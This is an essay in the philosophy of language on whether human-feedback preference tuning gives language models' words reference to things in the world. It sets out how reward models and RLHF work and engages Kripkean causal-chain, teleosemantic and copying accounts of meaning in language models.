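# Whether human feedback passes raters' meanings on to language models

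## What it means to say that raters pass meaning to a language model

A large language model is a program that produces text one piece at a time by working out which pieces are likely to come next. It learns to do this in pretraining, where it predicts the next piece of text in a very large body of human writing and an algorithm corrects its internal numbers, called weights, after each error. Most developers then add preference tuning, in which people called raters compare or score the model's answers and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. The best-known form of preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

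Philosophers ask whether a language model's words stand for anything, as the word "coconut" stands for coconuts when a person says it. This relation is called reference. Referential grounding is whatever connects a word or an inner state to a thing, and not just to other words. A language model has never come across a coconut, but raters have, and some philosophers hold that ratings therefore connect the model's words to the world.

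### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020) gave the best-known version of the worry about text-only learning in *Climbing towards NLU*. Two English speakers, stranded on neighbouring islands, talk by telegraph through an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and does not know what the messages are about, but it is extremely good at noticing which signals follow which. It then cuts the cable and starts answering both islanders itself. Its replies may look sensible, but when it sends the signal for "coconut", it does not seem to mean coconuts or anything else. Bender and Koller take meaning to be a relation between expressions and what a speaker intends to communicate, and the octopus had access only to the expressions.

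They also expected the octopus to be caught if an islander asked how to build a coconut catapult, because it would have no useful reply. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that current language models often answer this sort of question plausibly, and they retell the story with an octopus that is never caught. Their version is more useful here because it separates how good the replies are from whether they are about anything. They trace the underlying puzzle to Stevan Harnad, who in 1990 imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains Chinese words only with more Chinese words, so the dictionary never connects them to anything outside it.

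The word "coconut" went down the cable because an islander saw a coconut, so a chain of causes already runs from coconuts to the octopus. If the octopus lacks something, it must be something other than causal connection as such. Anyone who thinks raters can help must explain what they add to this chain.

A change to the octopus story illustrates the reply. Suppose the octopus sends the islander two recipes for making rope from coconut husk, and the islander tries both and taps once for the one that held. After thousands of such exchanges, what the octopus sends depends on how husks and ropes behave, and not only on which signals tend to follow which. Raters play roughly the same role for a language model as this islander does for the octopus, except that they seldom test the answers they rate. According to the reply, raters have the contact with things that the model lacks, and their feedback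 passes it on.

### How preference tuning works

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe, which goes back to InstructGPT, the OpenAI model presented in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A pretrained model does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy, as if writing a quiz. Developers therefore first train it on examples of instructions with good responses.

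Then come the raters. The model produces two answers, A and B, to the same prompt, and a rater chooses one. Nobody could judge every answer that a model produces during training, so developers use the recorded choices to train a stand-in, the reward model. This is usually a copy of the language model with a small addition that makes it output a single number, r, for any prompt and answer. The number connects to the raters' choices through a formula from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons:

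P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If the two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is one half. If A leads by one point, the chance is about 0.73, and if it leads by three points, about 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). When A leads by one point and the rater chose A, this loss is about 0.31 and the correction is small. If she chose B, the loss is about 1.31 and the correction is larger. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score changes none of them. A score therefore ranks an answer against other answers to the same prompt, and does not measure truth, or anything else, on an absolute scale.

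In the last step the language model answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The algorithm tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ starting model).

The KL term (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from those it started with, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Developers include this penalty because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and optimising too hard against it can produce answers that score well but aren't what people wanted. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, trains the model on the recorded choices without a separate reward model.

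Two details of this procedure matter for meaning. The reward applies to a whole answer, so it does not show which word or claim earned it. And in the standard case the rater writes nothing, since a model produces both answers. Lambert thinks this stage mostly changes a model's style, tone and format, and teaches it preferences that are hard to put into words. He does not think this makes the stage superficial. Still, much of what raters pass on may have little to do with what words such as "coconut" mean.

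### One rating from the pan to the page

Suppose the prompt is "How can I tell when oil is hot enough for frying?" Answer A is to drop in a cube of bread and see whether it sizzles and browns. Answer B is to wait until the oil boils, at 100 °C. The rater has fried a lot of food and remembers how hot oil shimmers and what it does to bread. She also knows that water boils at 100 °C but oil does not. She judges that A would work and B would not, so she clicks on A.

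The oil helps explain everything that happens up to the rater's click. After the click, the file contains only a prompt, two answers and a mark showing that she picked A. Her memory of the pan and her reason for picking A are not recorded. The record would be the same if she had picked A for its friendlier tone.

The reward model now has to score A above B using only text. It could do so by favouring answers that mention bread, answers that offer a test a cook can carry out, or answers without numbers. One comparison isn't enough to determine which. Thousands of comparisons on many subjects rule out many such possibilities, leaving the features of text that best predict the clicks. The rater need not be involved once reinforcement learning begins. The language model answers other prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the language model's weights shift a little each time. Some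 months later, a user asks about doughnuts, and the language model suggests testing the oil with a bit of bread.

A rating carries information about a thing only to the extent that the thing helped decide the rating. We can test whether that reply depends on hot oil through the rater by imagining that the oil behaved differently. If frying oil boiled at 100 °C, she would have found this out at her stove and clicked on B, and her rating would have pushed the weights the other way. The reply can therefore depend on the oil through her rating, though the pretraining text would have been different too, which makes it hard to say how much of the final answer comes from the ratings. But if she chose A for its tone, she would have clicked on it however the oil behaved.

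Even in the good case, a rating only pushes the model towards one text over another. It doesn't pair the word "oil" with actual oil, and the model had already used the word in its answers before the rater saw them. If ratings do connect words to things, they must do so less directly than by pointing and naming.

### Original, derived and inherited meaning

Philosophers call aboutness "intentionality". Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, illustrate it with a belief, which can be about icebergs, and an iceberg, which is not about anything. A book can also be about something, such as Paris, but it seems to get its aboutness from the people who write and read it, whereas a belief does not seem to need a reader. This difference is the usual reason for distinguishing original meaning, which many writers call intrinsic, from derived meaning, which something has only because a being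 with meaningful thoughts made it, uses it or interprets it.

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) illustrates the difference with a thermometer that shows 22 °C. The display is about the temperature only because people design and read thermometers. When someone looks into a yard and thinks "There is a dog in the yard", the thought is about the dog without such help, and it is false if there is no dog. Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer in this respect.

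The line is less clear than it looks, as a case from Coelho Mollo and Millière shows. Most people have never been near enriched uranium. They learned the word "uranium" from teachers and journalists, who learned it from others, and so on back to people who worked with the material. In one sense, then, the word's meaning is derived. Yet if someone writes about uranium in a diary that nobody will ever open, the entry is still about uranium. The word got its meaning through other people, but it now has that meaning whether or not anyone interprets it.

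"Derived" thus has two senses. Meaning is derived in the first sense if it came from something else that already had meaning, and in the second if it would disappear without someone to interpret it. The thermometer's display is derived in both senses, while most people's "uranium" is derived only in the first. Coelho Mollo and Millière count representations like "uranium" as having intrinsic meaning, but call them "non-basic" because they draw on other states that were already meaningful. Their example of a basic representation is the activity of edge-detecting cells in the visual cortex, which is derived in neither sense.

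"Inherited" is a better word for meaning acquired from earlier users, because it leaves open whether the meaning still depends on them. We can then accept that any meaning a model's outputs have comes from people, and still ask whether the outputs are like the thermometer's display or the diary entry.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think language models are in much the same position with "uranium" as most humans are. The example shows only that inheritance and independence can go together. A person who inherits "uranium" has seen metal and felt weight, and she can mean by the word whatever the experts mean. A text-only model inherits everything, including its words for metal and weight. Either something else must do for the model what these abilities do for her, or there must be a reason the model can do without them.

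### Three readings of the reply

The claim that raters pass meaning on to a model has at least three readings, which would be true under quite different conditions.

On the most modest reading of the claim, the model's answer has derived meaning, as a thermometer's display does. This requires only people who read the answers as English, or who built the system to produce answers they could read. Such people are hard to deny, but they would exist without any preference tuning, and a rater is just one more of them, since users can read a purely pretrained model's output in the same way.

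Some philosophers would not call this meaning. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) describe an ant whose trail in the sand accidentally spells out a sentence about a bat. A passer-by will read the sentence and may wonder which kind of bat, but if pressed she will agree that the trail itself has no meaning. They call the meaning she supplies "ersatz", and they think users supply the same kind of meaning to chatbots' outputs. By contrast, a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has derived meaning, because Carson's text had meaning and the copier preserved it.

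A defender of this reading who wants to give raters a role of their own would therefore have to argue that rating works like photocopying, so that something the raters meant survives in the output. That looks difficult, because the rater in the frying example wrote nothing that a machine could copy and, as Coelho Mollo and Millière observe, most of what these models produce is new sentences that no particular person ever thought or said. Comparing raters with the technicians who calibrate a thermometer may be more promising, though the meaning would then depend on the purposes of the people who build and adjust the system.

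On a more ambitious reading, raters are a link in a communication chain of the kind the philosopher Saul Kripke described. Someone names a thing, others pick up the name, and each later speaker refers to the thing through the earlier uses, however little she knows about it. Kripke added that whoever receives a name must have a deferential intention, which means intending to use the name for what the giver used it for. A man who hears of Napoleon and decides to call his pet aardvark "Napoleon" lacks this intention, so his use of the name for the aardvark is not part of the chain. If Kripke's condition holds, this reading requires the model to have a deferential intention, or some inner state with the same function.

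Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, in work of 2024 that Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss, require much less. In an example adapted from theirs, Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable web page that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this to her teacher, her claim is false, because the proof was Gödel's, but it is still about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that it is enough to acquire a word by interacting with a community in which it has a history of use. If an intention is also necessary, a general intention to belong to the community is enough, and they see no clear argument that a language model could not have one.

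Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that even Lucy's deference involves more, because she formed a concept of Peano from the page, and that concept explains why she later uses the name. They find nothing comparable in a language model, partly because, on their account, such models learn to predict tokens (the small units of text they process) throughout training, including when they are tuned on human feedback. This claim about tuning seems too broad. It fits the stage where a model learns from example answers, but in RLHF, as Lambert stresses, the training signal concerns which whole response is better, and the model has no given text to match. Correcting the claim removes one of their reasons but doesn't show that a language model has the intention they require.

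The chain reading also has a gap, even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right about intentions. Lucy got the name from a page that used it, but a rater only chooses between texts in which the model has already produced the name. She is a link in the chain only if choosing a sentence counts as using its words, perhaps in the way that an editor who approves a sentence takes responsibility for it. That idea is not absurd, but it needs an argument. And if pretraining had already joined the model to the chain, as Mandelkern and Linzen believe, then raters add at most a second connection between the word and something it was already connected to.

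Coelho Mollo and Millière defend the remaining reading, on which ratings give the model's internal states world-involving functions. The idea of function comes from biology. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts helped their owners survive by pumping blood, which is why hearts still exist. A state inside a system can similarly get a function through evolution or learning. On the theory of content they draw from this idea, a state represents a feature of the world when it carries information about that feature, the system uses it because it carries that information, and selection or learning kept it for that reason. The state must also be able to misrepresent the feature, just as a heart can fail to pump.

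For preference tuning, this requires that some of the model's internal states became established because they varied with the facts, such as what hot oil does to bread, and because this helped to produce answers that raters preferred. The raters' choices must therefore have depended on the facts often enough, and the reward model, which works on text alone, must have preserved that dependence. The dependence must also have shaped states that track the facts. If Lambert is right about style, the states may instead track friendliness or a neat layout. These conditions are largely empirical, and they could hold for one subject and fail for another. This reading needs no deferential intention and, once the function is in place, no interpreter, and it would group the model's words with the diary rather than the thermometer.

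Facts about training may not settle the matter for everyone, however. Keshet holds that a thermometer with a wrong reading is only malfunctioning, not mistaken. On the theory that Coelho Mollo and Millière rely on, a state misrepresents the world when it malfunctions at its job of carrying information, and getting the world wrong at this basic level requires nothing more. Keshet also requires a subject for whom the content means something, while Coelho Mollo and Millière set understanding aside and claim only that the states refer. Both sides use the word "intrinsic", but in different senses, so the same model, with the same history of ratings, could have intrinsic meaning in their sense and lack it in his.

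## A model trained on text with no ratings

Suppose a developer stops after pretraining. The model has learned to continue human text, but no rater has compared its answers. Someone types "The standard axioms of arithmetic bear the name of Giuseppe", and the model adds "Peano". If this word already refers to the Italian mathematician, ratings cannot have connected it to him. Anyone who thinks that raters supply reference then has to explain what pretraining failed to provide.

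A model trained on text with no ratings may answer a question with more questions, but this does not affect whether its words refer. If its word "Germany" refers to anything, a quiz question it writes about the capital of Germany is about Germany, even if the question is useless as a reply.

In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), Koch asks whether the names in a language model's output refer to things. He assumes that language models have no mental states, and he leaves open whether a model itself refers to anything. If a random letter generator happened to print "Kripke was a philosopher", Koch would not count the result as an English sentence, let alone one about Kripke. When Koch writes the same words, they are about Kripke. He wants to know whether a language model's output resembles the generator's or his own.

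### Lucy's mistake about Peano

Lucy's only belief about Peano, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, was false. Her case seems to count against an older and natural theory, usually credited to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, on which a name refers to whatever fits the description speakers associate with it. Lucy's description fits Kurt Gödel, so the theory implies that she was talking about Gödel and that what she told her teacher was true, which seems wrong. Kripke made a similar point about Peano. Many people know Peano only as the discoverer of the axioms that bear his name. Richard Dedekind apparently discovered them first, but those people are not talking about Dedekind.

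In Kripke's alternative, people first fix a name's referent by pointing to the thing or describing it, and the communication chain then passes the name to other speakers, who use it for the same referent. Someone who cannot tell the physicist Richard Feynman from his colleague Murray Gell-Mann can still refer to Feynman, even if she has forgotten where she heard the name.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) apply this picture to training text. They agree with Bender and Koller that a word's form does not determine what it refers to, but they add that the words in a training corpus have histories. People wrote "Peano" in textbooks, letters and web pages because they had learned the name from others, and those uses trace back to Peano. The model got the word from such texts, much as Lucy got it from her web page. Mandelkern and Linzen see no reason why ignorance should keep the model from referring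 to Peano if it doesn't keep Lucy from doing so.

On this view, the history that fixes a word's reference need not be visible in the text. Mandelkern and Linzen use the philosopher Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its rivers contain a different compound, XYZ, instead of H2O. People there call it "water". Before anyone knew chemistry, speakers on the two planets had the same beliefs about "water" but referred to different liquids. By the same reasoning, two models trained on identical text, one on each planet, would have identical weights, but their word "water" would refer to different liquids. Some readers will take this as a reason to reject the view, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye use a related case to argue against the idea that models are sensitive to meaning at all.

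Ostertag (2025) objects in *Language Models and Externalism* that a word's history alone cannot fix its reference. History can explain why "water" on Earth refers to H2O rather than XYZ, since there was never any XYZ here, but not why it refers to H2O rather than oxygen, since wherever people found water there was oxygen too. Saying that ordinary speakers defer to chemists does not obviously help, because chemists also ask for a glass of water when they are thirsty, and even in the laboratory what they count as water varies with the experiment. Something has to determine which item in the word's history it refers to, and a theory that leaves out beliefs and intentions has little else that could do this.

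Ostertag's objection seems right about how a word first gets its referent, but a model doesn't need to give the word one. Human speakers had already settled, by whatever means, that "water" refers to the compound and not to one of its elements. The remaining question is whether a model that acquires the word also acquires what they settled. The objection therefore leaves room for a narrower claim, that humans fix reference with the help of their intentions and that text can then carry it to a system that has no intentions. Kripke's own account of how names are passed on is an obstacle to that claim.

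### What a learner has to intend

Kripke required that someone who learns a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. A man who names his aardvark "Napoleon" lacks that intention, and a pretrained model that has no intentions seems to lack it too.

Koch replies by asking what a person must intend, and when. Requiring Lucy to intend to refer to a particular man whom she could identify would be too strict, because on Kripke's picture she needn't be able to identify him. She might instead intend to refer to whomever earlier users referred to, but people mostly use names automatically, without forming that intention each time. Koch concludes that once a name has entered someone's vocabulary, it keeps its reference as long as she does not decide to use it differently, a condition easily met by a system that never decides anything.

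Koch accepts that learning a name requires something to secure continuity between other people's past uses and the learner's future ones. He thinks a deferential intention plausibly does this in humans, while a language model's design does it because developers build the model to keep using words as the training texts use them. Kripke required the deferential intention to exclude people who take a name and use it for something else. A designer can exclude such cases by building a system that keeps to the existing use. Koch regards pretraining as the essential step, so on his account the model has borrowed the reference of "Peano" before raters give any feedback.

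Koch says that a system can be built so that cases like the aardvark "cannot occur", and that language models are built this way. This is too strong as it stands, because if a user writes a story about an aardvark named Napoleon, the model will probably go on using the name for the aardvark. Koch can reply that the model is still following someone's usage, in this case the user's, since he allows that a chatbot can pick up a name from a user's message and keep its reference within that conversation. But then the design ensures only that the model continues whichever use the context makes relevant, and we need to know how the model keeps the uses apart.

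In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* (2025), a reply to Koch, Green tries to show that language models' words can refer without relying on claims about design. Someone who knows no Swahili can say "Mbwa anabweka" with some sense of which word is the noun and which the verb, and "mbwa" will still refer to dogs. If dust happened to settle in the shape of those letters, it would not form words. Green groups language models with the speaker rather than the dust because they are sensitive to grammar. Koch replies in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that the speaker must also intend to produce a Swahili sentence. A person whose cough sounds exactly like "go" has not used the word. That may be right, but Koch has already let design stand in for intention in his own argument, and he doesn't make clear why Green could not do the same.

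Hattiangadi and Schoubye keep the requirement, but the intentions they have in mind are implicit, so Lucy need not be able to describe the concept that explains her use of the name. If she later named her own aardvark "Peano", she would have to acquire a second concept, which would explain her use of the name for the animal. They reject Mandelkern and Linzen's lightweight condition because a general intention to belong to the English-speaking community would not distinguish the two uses.

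Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?* points to speech that seems to need very little intention, such as a two-year-old saying "want" while pointing at a cookie, or an official pronouncing a couple married in words whose force comes from the office. These are good counterexamples to theories that require a speaker to intend her audience to recognise her intention. They are weaker against Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, because a two-year-old can have a thought about a cookie that explains what she says. Their view requires a model to have an inner state that stands for Peano, as distinct from anyone or anything else with that name, and that explains the output. Whether a model has such a state depends partly on how it works inside.

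### Many people called Muhammad

Cappelen and Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), argue that existing theories of meaning are too closely modelled on human beings. Their proposal for names adapts an idea from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who was troubled by cases in which a name's reference changes without anyone intending it. "Madagascar" seems to have once named part of the African mainland. Europeans misunderstood what they heard and applied the name to the island, though they meant to use it as others did. That intention did not prevent the change, so Evans looked instead at the information speakers associate with a name. He proposed that a name refers to the dominant causal source of that information, whether or not the information is true.

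Evans's account concerned information in people's minds. Cappelen and Dever drop this restriction, so that a system can denote the object that is the dominant causal source of a body of information given to it in training. The information that comes with "Peano" in a large corpus concerns his work on arithmetic, his years in Turin and the simplified Latin he devised, and most of it exists because of things Peano did. On this proposal, then, the model refers to Peano, as expected. It is less clear that Lucy does, because her only piece of information comes ultimately from something Gödel did. The model might therefore have a better claim to refer to Peano than she has, and someone who finds that absurd has a reason to prefer Kripke's chain.

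Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people have the name Muhammad, while the model has one vector (a list of numbers) for it. There may be no single person who is the dominant source of that vector, or it may be the boxer Muhammad Ali, in which case the model refers to Ali even when it tells another Muhammad his credit score. They make the same objection about ambiguous words. If someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and it answers that a bat can, Hattiangadi and Schoubye think there is no fact about whether "bat" means the animal or the sports equipment.

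The claim about a single vector is true only of the first step. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, begins by looking up a fixed vector for each token. It then passes the vectors through many layers, each of which uses an operation called attention to add information from earlier positions to the current vector. Two occurrences of "Muhammad", one after a paragraph about the heavyweight title and one in a letter from a bank, will start with the same vector but end up with different ones. These later vectors determine what the model writes next. In the exchange about flying mammals, the question has already affected the vectors that produce "bat", and the sentences that follow will be about the animal rather than cricket equipment.

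This reply has limits. In models that read from left to right, only earlier words can affect the state at a given position. If a model wrote "A bat is stuck in the window" with no earlier text, there might be no fact about which kind of bat it was. A difference between two states also shows only that the model separates two uses of a word, not that each state stands for a person or an animal. Still, Hattiangadi and Schoubye relied on the single vector to argue that a model has nothing that could play the part of Lucy's two concepts, and their argument does not work for the later layers.

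Cappelen and Dever's principle needs a further change to cover the credit score. It mentions only information supplied in training, but the customer's name reaches the model through a record in its prompt. Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, describes a father and son, both called Samuel, who share an email account and receive automatic messages from a bank. Each message refers to the man whose form it came from, although nobody at the bank has either man in mind. Cappelen and Dever could say something similar about the credit score if they also counted the prompt as a source of information.

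Hattiangadi and Schoubye's deeper worry is that most effects do not represent their causes. Sunburn has a dominant causal source, the sun, but does not name it. So a causal theory needs a further condition to distinguish the word "Peano" from sunburn. Coelho Mollo and Millière propose a world-involving function, which pretraining alone might create. Another possibility is that the model's words are copies of words that already had meaning.

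### From the photocopier to the language model

Lederman and Mahowald develop the last idea in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024). They start from a view they call bibliotechnism, which holds that language models are tools for passing on what people have written, like libraries and printing presses, and have no beliefs or intentions of their own. If that is right, any meaning in the models' output must be "derivative". When an author writes "Shakespeare", the word has basic meaning. In copies of her book, it has derivative meaning because of what she wrote.

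A copy inherits this kind of meaning from the original, even if no one reads the copy. In one of Lederman and Mahowald's examples, a loose page flies into a malfunctioning photocopier, which accidentally copies it. The name "Shakespeare" on the copies still refers to the poet. So the causal connection to the author's words matters, but no one has to supervise the copying or intend anything by it.

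A photocopier only reproduces whole pages, while a language model writes new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald close the gap in steps, using simple programs called n-gram models. Such a program chooses each word by looking at the n − 1 words before it and counting what came next in its training text:

P(next word | previous n − 1 words) = count(those words followed by the next word) / count(those words).

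If n is 1,000, almost every run of 999 words in the corpus occurs only once, so the program just copies its source, and its sentences mean what the originals meant. If n is 1, the formula ignores context and depends only on how common each word is. We can imagine this program repeatedly drawing a word at random from the whole corpus and copying it. Lederman and Mahowald think that each word it prints still has its meaning. If it prints "Peano", that word refers to Peano because it is a copy of a word that did.

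But the string as a whole is normally gibberish. Very rarely, the program will print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", and Lederman and Mahowald judge that this has no meaning as a sentence, because only chance put the words together. They compare it to sand that the wind has blown into the shape of a sentence. They are nearly as doubtful about n = 2 and n = 3. When a two-word model prints "Shakespeare wrote plays", it picks "plays" because that word often follows "wrote", and "Shakespeare" affects the choice only through "wrote".

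A new sentence needs something to hold its words together, which Lederman and Mahowald call "glue". They imagine a program that takes real sentences and replaces each name with another at random. It might turn a sentence about Shakespeare's birth into "Plato was born in 1564". This new sentence is meaningful, even though it is false and perhaps nobody has ever thought it. The program takes the name from one place and the structure from another, and reliably preserves both.

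They then propose a rough test for whether a system is sensitive to a feature of its training text. The system passes if text with the feature would reliably lead to output with the feature, and text without it would reliably lead to output without it. The feature they choose is intelligibility, which a string has if someone could understand it by the conventions of English. Grammar alone isn't enough, because "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but means nothing. Language models seem to pass, since they almost always produce intelligible text and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. The output doesn't have to be true, so a model that gets Shakespeare's birthday wrong still passes.

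The test also helps with another of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's objections, which is that tokens are often fragments of words, chosen because they are common strings and not because they mean anything, so information about which units are meaningful gets lost. Lederman and Mahowald consider a program that generates text by counting sequences of n letters. With n = 1 it prints jumbled letters. With n = 10 it might print real words quite reliably, and then they would say that its words have derivative meaning, even though it handles only letters. Similarly, a photocopier reproduces words although it responds only to ink. On this account the size of the units matters less than whether the whole process preserves words and sentences.

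Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with a dilemma about understanding. If understanding a sentence only means finding some interpretation for it, then intelligibility is easy to achieve, and the sentence has no more than the ersatz meaning that a reader gives to an ant's trail. If it means working out what the producer meant, then nobody can understand a model's output, because the model meant nothing by it. The second half of the dilemma looks too strong. Someone who reads a photocopied page works out what the author meant, not what the photocopier meant, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that the page is meaningful. But a new sentence poses a difficulty for Lederman and Mahowald, because it has no single author whose meaning a reader could work out. They can appeal to the many authors who wrote "Peano" for the name, and to the conventions of English for the rest. It is hard to say whether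 that is enough for a whole sentence, though this may not matter for the reference of a single name.

### Counting words and using them

Wheeler's objection to Koch could also be raised against the comparison with copying. Someone might estimate how often "and" occurs in the average philosophy book by counting its occurrences in books by Kant and A. J. Ayer. The count would be the same whether or not Kant and Ayer were saying something. Wheeler thinks that training uses internet posts in this way, purely as data about which sequences of words are probable. The people who wrote the posts were referring to things, but the model does not take up their words as another speaker would, any more than the person counting does. Wheeler supports this with ChatGPT's account of how it works, which adds little because the program is largely repeating public descriptions.

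Lederman and Mahowald imagine the single-word model copying words directly from the corpus. A programmer could instead count every word, delete the corpus, and have a machine print words at random in the recorded proportions. The output would look the same, but the table of counts lists "Peano" as an index does, without using the name to talk about anybody. If Wheeler is right, the first machine's "Peano" might refer while the second machine's does not. Language models are closer to the second machine because they keep statistics about their training text rather than copies of it, apart from passages they have memorised.

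It is hard to see why deleting the corpus should matter so much. The second machine also prints "Peano" only because people wrote about him, and the more they wrote, the more often it prints the name. But anyone who thinks that reference depends on a word's history has to care what kind of history it is, and can't assume that counting is the right kind. Leighton identifies this as the point where causal theories of meaning become contested for language models. Such theories can explain how perception gives thoughts their content, but they need a further account of how that connection survives as it passes from perceivers to speakers, then to texts, and then to statistical training.

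Koch's reply to Green is in effect a reply to Wheeler too, since both objected that models build vectors from the statistics of words, which people apparently do not do. Koch says he never claimed that the two processes were alike. He claimed that developers design models to continue human usage, and the models may do this through statistics. He also thinks it doesn't matter that a model cannot look at a beach ball and call it red, because the causal theory never required speakers to recognise what they refer to.

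Wheeler's example also understates how much information a model's statistics contain. A count of "and" discards nearly everything in the books, but a model that predicts the next word from thousands of earlier ones has to register who did what. Wheeler accepts that such a model has "implicitly internalized a semantics", and also that a duplicate assembled by accident and never trained on human writing would not be stating truths. So he and Koch both think that the meaning of a model's words depends on people having written meaningful posts. They disagree about how, because Wheeler denies that a communication chain passes that meaning to the model and appeals instead to what the designers intended the system to do.

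### How usage becomes numbers

In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) tries to supply part of the account that Leighton finds missing. Rhee accepts that a chain of uses can keep a word connected to its referent, but the chain does not explain how a model comes to treat "Paris" as the French capital in one conversation and as a town in Texas in another. To explain this, Rhee introduces the referential profile, which is roughly everything that lets people converge on the same thing when they use an expression. It includes descriptions, memories, the inferences people draw, the feelings they attach to the thing and the corrections they accept. The profile of someone who has lived in Paris includes its streets, but a model can inherit only the part of a profile that has left traces in language.

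Those traces enter the model through prediction. In the usual design, the model turns the text so far into a vector h, and it has another vector u for each word it might print. The probability of a word w is

P(w | text so far) = exp(h · u_w) / Σ_v exp(h · u_v),

where h · u_w multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the sum below the line runs over all the words v in the vocabulary. The better a word's vector lines up with h, the more probable the word.

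Suppose that each surname is a single token and that a passage about arithmetic has reached the word "Giuseppe". The model gives "Peano" a probability of 0.6 and "Verdi" 0.3. The author wrote "Peano". The correction moves the vector for "Peano" towards h in proportion to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and moves the vector for "Verdi" away from h in proportion to 0.3. It also adjusts the weights that produced h. A passage about opera produces a different h, and there the corrections make "Verdi" more probable. Over many passages, facts about who did what affect the weights, because those facts influenced what people wrote.

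A model has far more such profiles to store than separate places to put them. Rhee therefore expects them to overlap and be spread over many numbers, with the context bringing out the relevant one. Researchers studying the insides of models have found features that respond to particular entities, and neurons that matter for particular facts. Rhee treats these findings as indirect evidence, and claims only that models may have a form of reference that derives from language and differs from ours.

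This makes Wheeler's picture of mere counting less persuasive, and it describes states that could serve some of the functions of Lucy's concepts. It does not settle whether the model's "Peano" refers. Lucy refers to Peano even though her profile of him is almost empty and its one entry is false. If so thin a profile is enough for her, then reference does not depend on having a rich one. A rich profile affects how well a speaker or a model can go on talking about the thing. Anyone who thinks reference requires an intention to defer will not find that intention in the formula for the next word.

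### What would be left for raters to do

Ostertag accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if models can have referential intentions, or if reference doesn't require deference. He doubts that either condition holds.

If reference does not require deference, then training on text is enough for a model's words to refer, and "Peano" refers to Peano before any rater sees the model's output. Lederman and Mahowald draw this conclusion against Coelho Mollo and Millière. They reject any account on which feedback makes a radical difference to whether a model's words refer, because models without RLHF also produce text that seems meaningful. The same conclusion follows from Koch's view, which keeps Kripke's condition but lets the model's design satisfy it. Raters could still make the model's statements about Peano more accurate, or get it to answer questions about him instead of asking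 more, but the name would already refer to him.

If an intention to defer is necessary, and design cannot replace it, then pretraining leaves something out, and the question is whether raters can supply it. Raters intend to defer when they use "Peano" themselves, but clicking on an answer does not give the model that intention. Ratings might instead shape how the model uses the name. Raters could prefer answers that give up a false claim about Peano when a user produces good evidence, and that go on discussing the same man. A model with this habit would treat other people's use of the name as the standard for its own, which is a large part of what deferring is in Lucy's case.

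Koch would say that pretraining had already secured what matters for reference, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye would ask whether the model's habit comes with a concept of Peano. Ratings are essential to reference only on a view between these two, which holds that a trained habit can replace an intention and that preference tuning creates the right habit where pretraining did not.

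## A model tuned on judgements of factual accuracy

A model may not need an intention to defer, or a habit that takes its place, if its internal states can represent things in their own right. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that preference tuning can produce such states. Their clearest case is an imagined model whose raters judge only which of two answers contains more truth and fewer falsehoods, ignoring tone, length and layout. Real raters do not work like this, but the simplification is useful because it sets aside the worry that a model mostly learns style from ratings.

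The model has already been pretrained and has learned to follow instructions. When asked for the capital of Australia, it sometimes answers "Canberra" and sometimes "Sydney". Raters compare pairs of its answers, and training makes the more accurate ones more likely. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that some of the model's internal states acquire the world-involving function of tracking the facts that accurate answers depend on, and that these states refer to what they track. Whether this follows depends on a theory of what makes something a representation.

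### What a state needs in order to represent something

Sunburn carries information about the sun without representing it. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore count a state as a representation only if a system uses it because of the information it carries, as an animal uses the smell of smoke when it runs from a fire.

The fact that a system uses a state still doesn't explain how that state could be wrong. In the Kanizsa illusion, dark discs with wedges missing make people see a triangle whose edges nobody drew. Cells in the visual cortex that normally respond to edges also respond to this illusion. If these cells represented whatever makes them fire, they would represent this arrangement of discs as well as edges, and they could never be wrong. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) credits the philosopher Jerry Fodor with the general point that the causes of a state do not settle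 what it represents.

The usual remedy is to appeal to functions. On the selected-effects theory, a trait's function is the effect that explains why animals have the trait. A heart's thumping helps doctors, but it is not the heart's function because it does not explain why animals have hearts. Animals have edge-detecting cells because earlier cells of this kind helped their owners by responding to real edges. A cell that fires at the illusory triangle is failing to perform its function, and on this theory that failure is a misrepresentation.

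*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) draws on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who counts learning from feedback as a kind of selection alongside evolution. On this view, selection can happen within a single lifetime. If an animal repeats what brought it food and drops what did not, getting food explains why it still behaves as it does.

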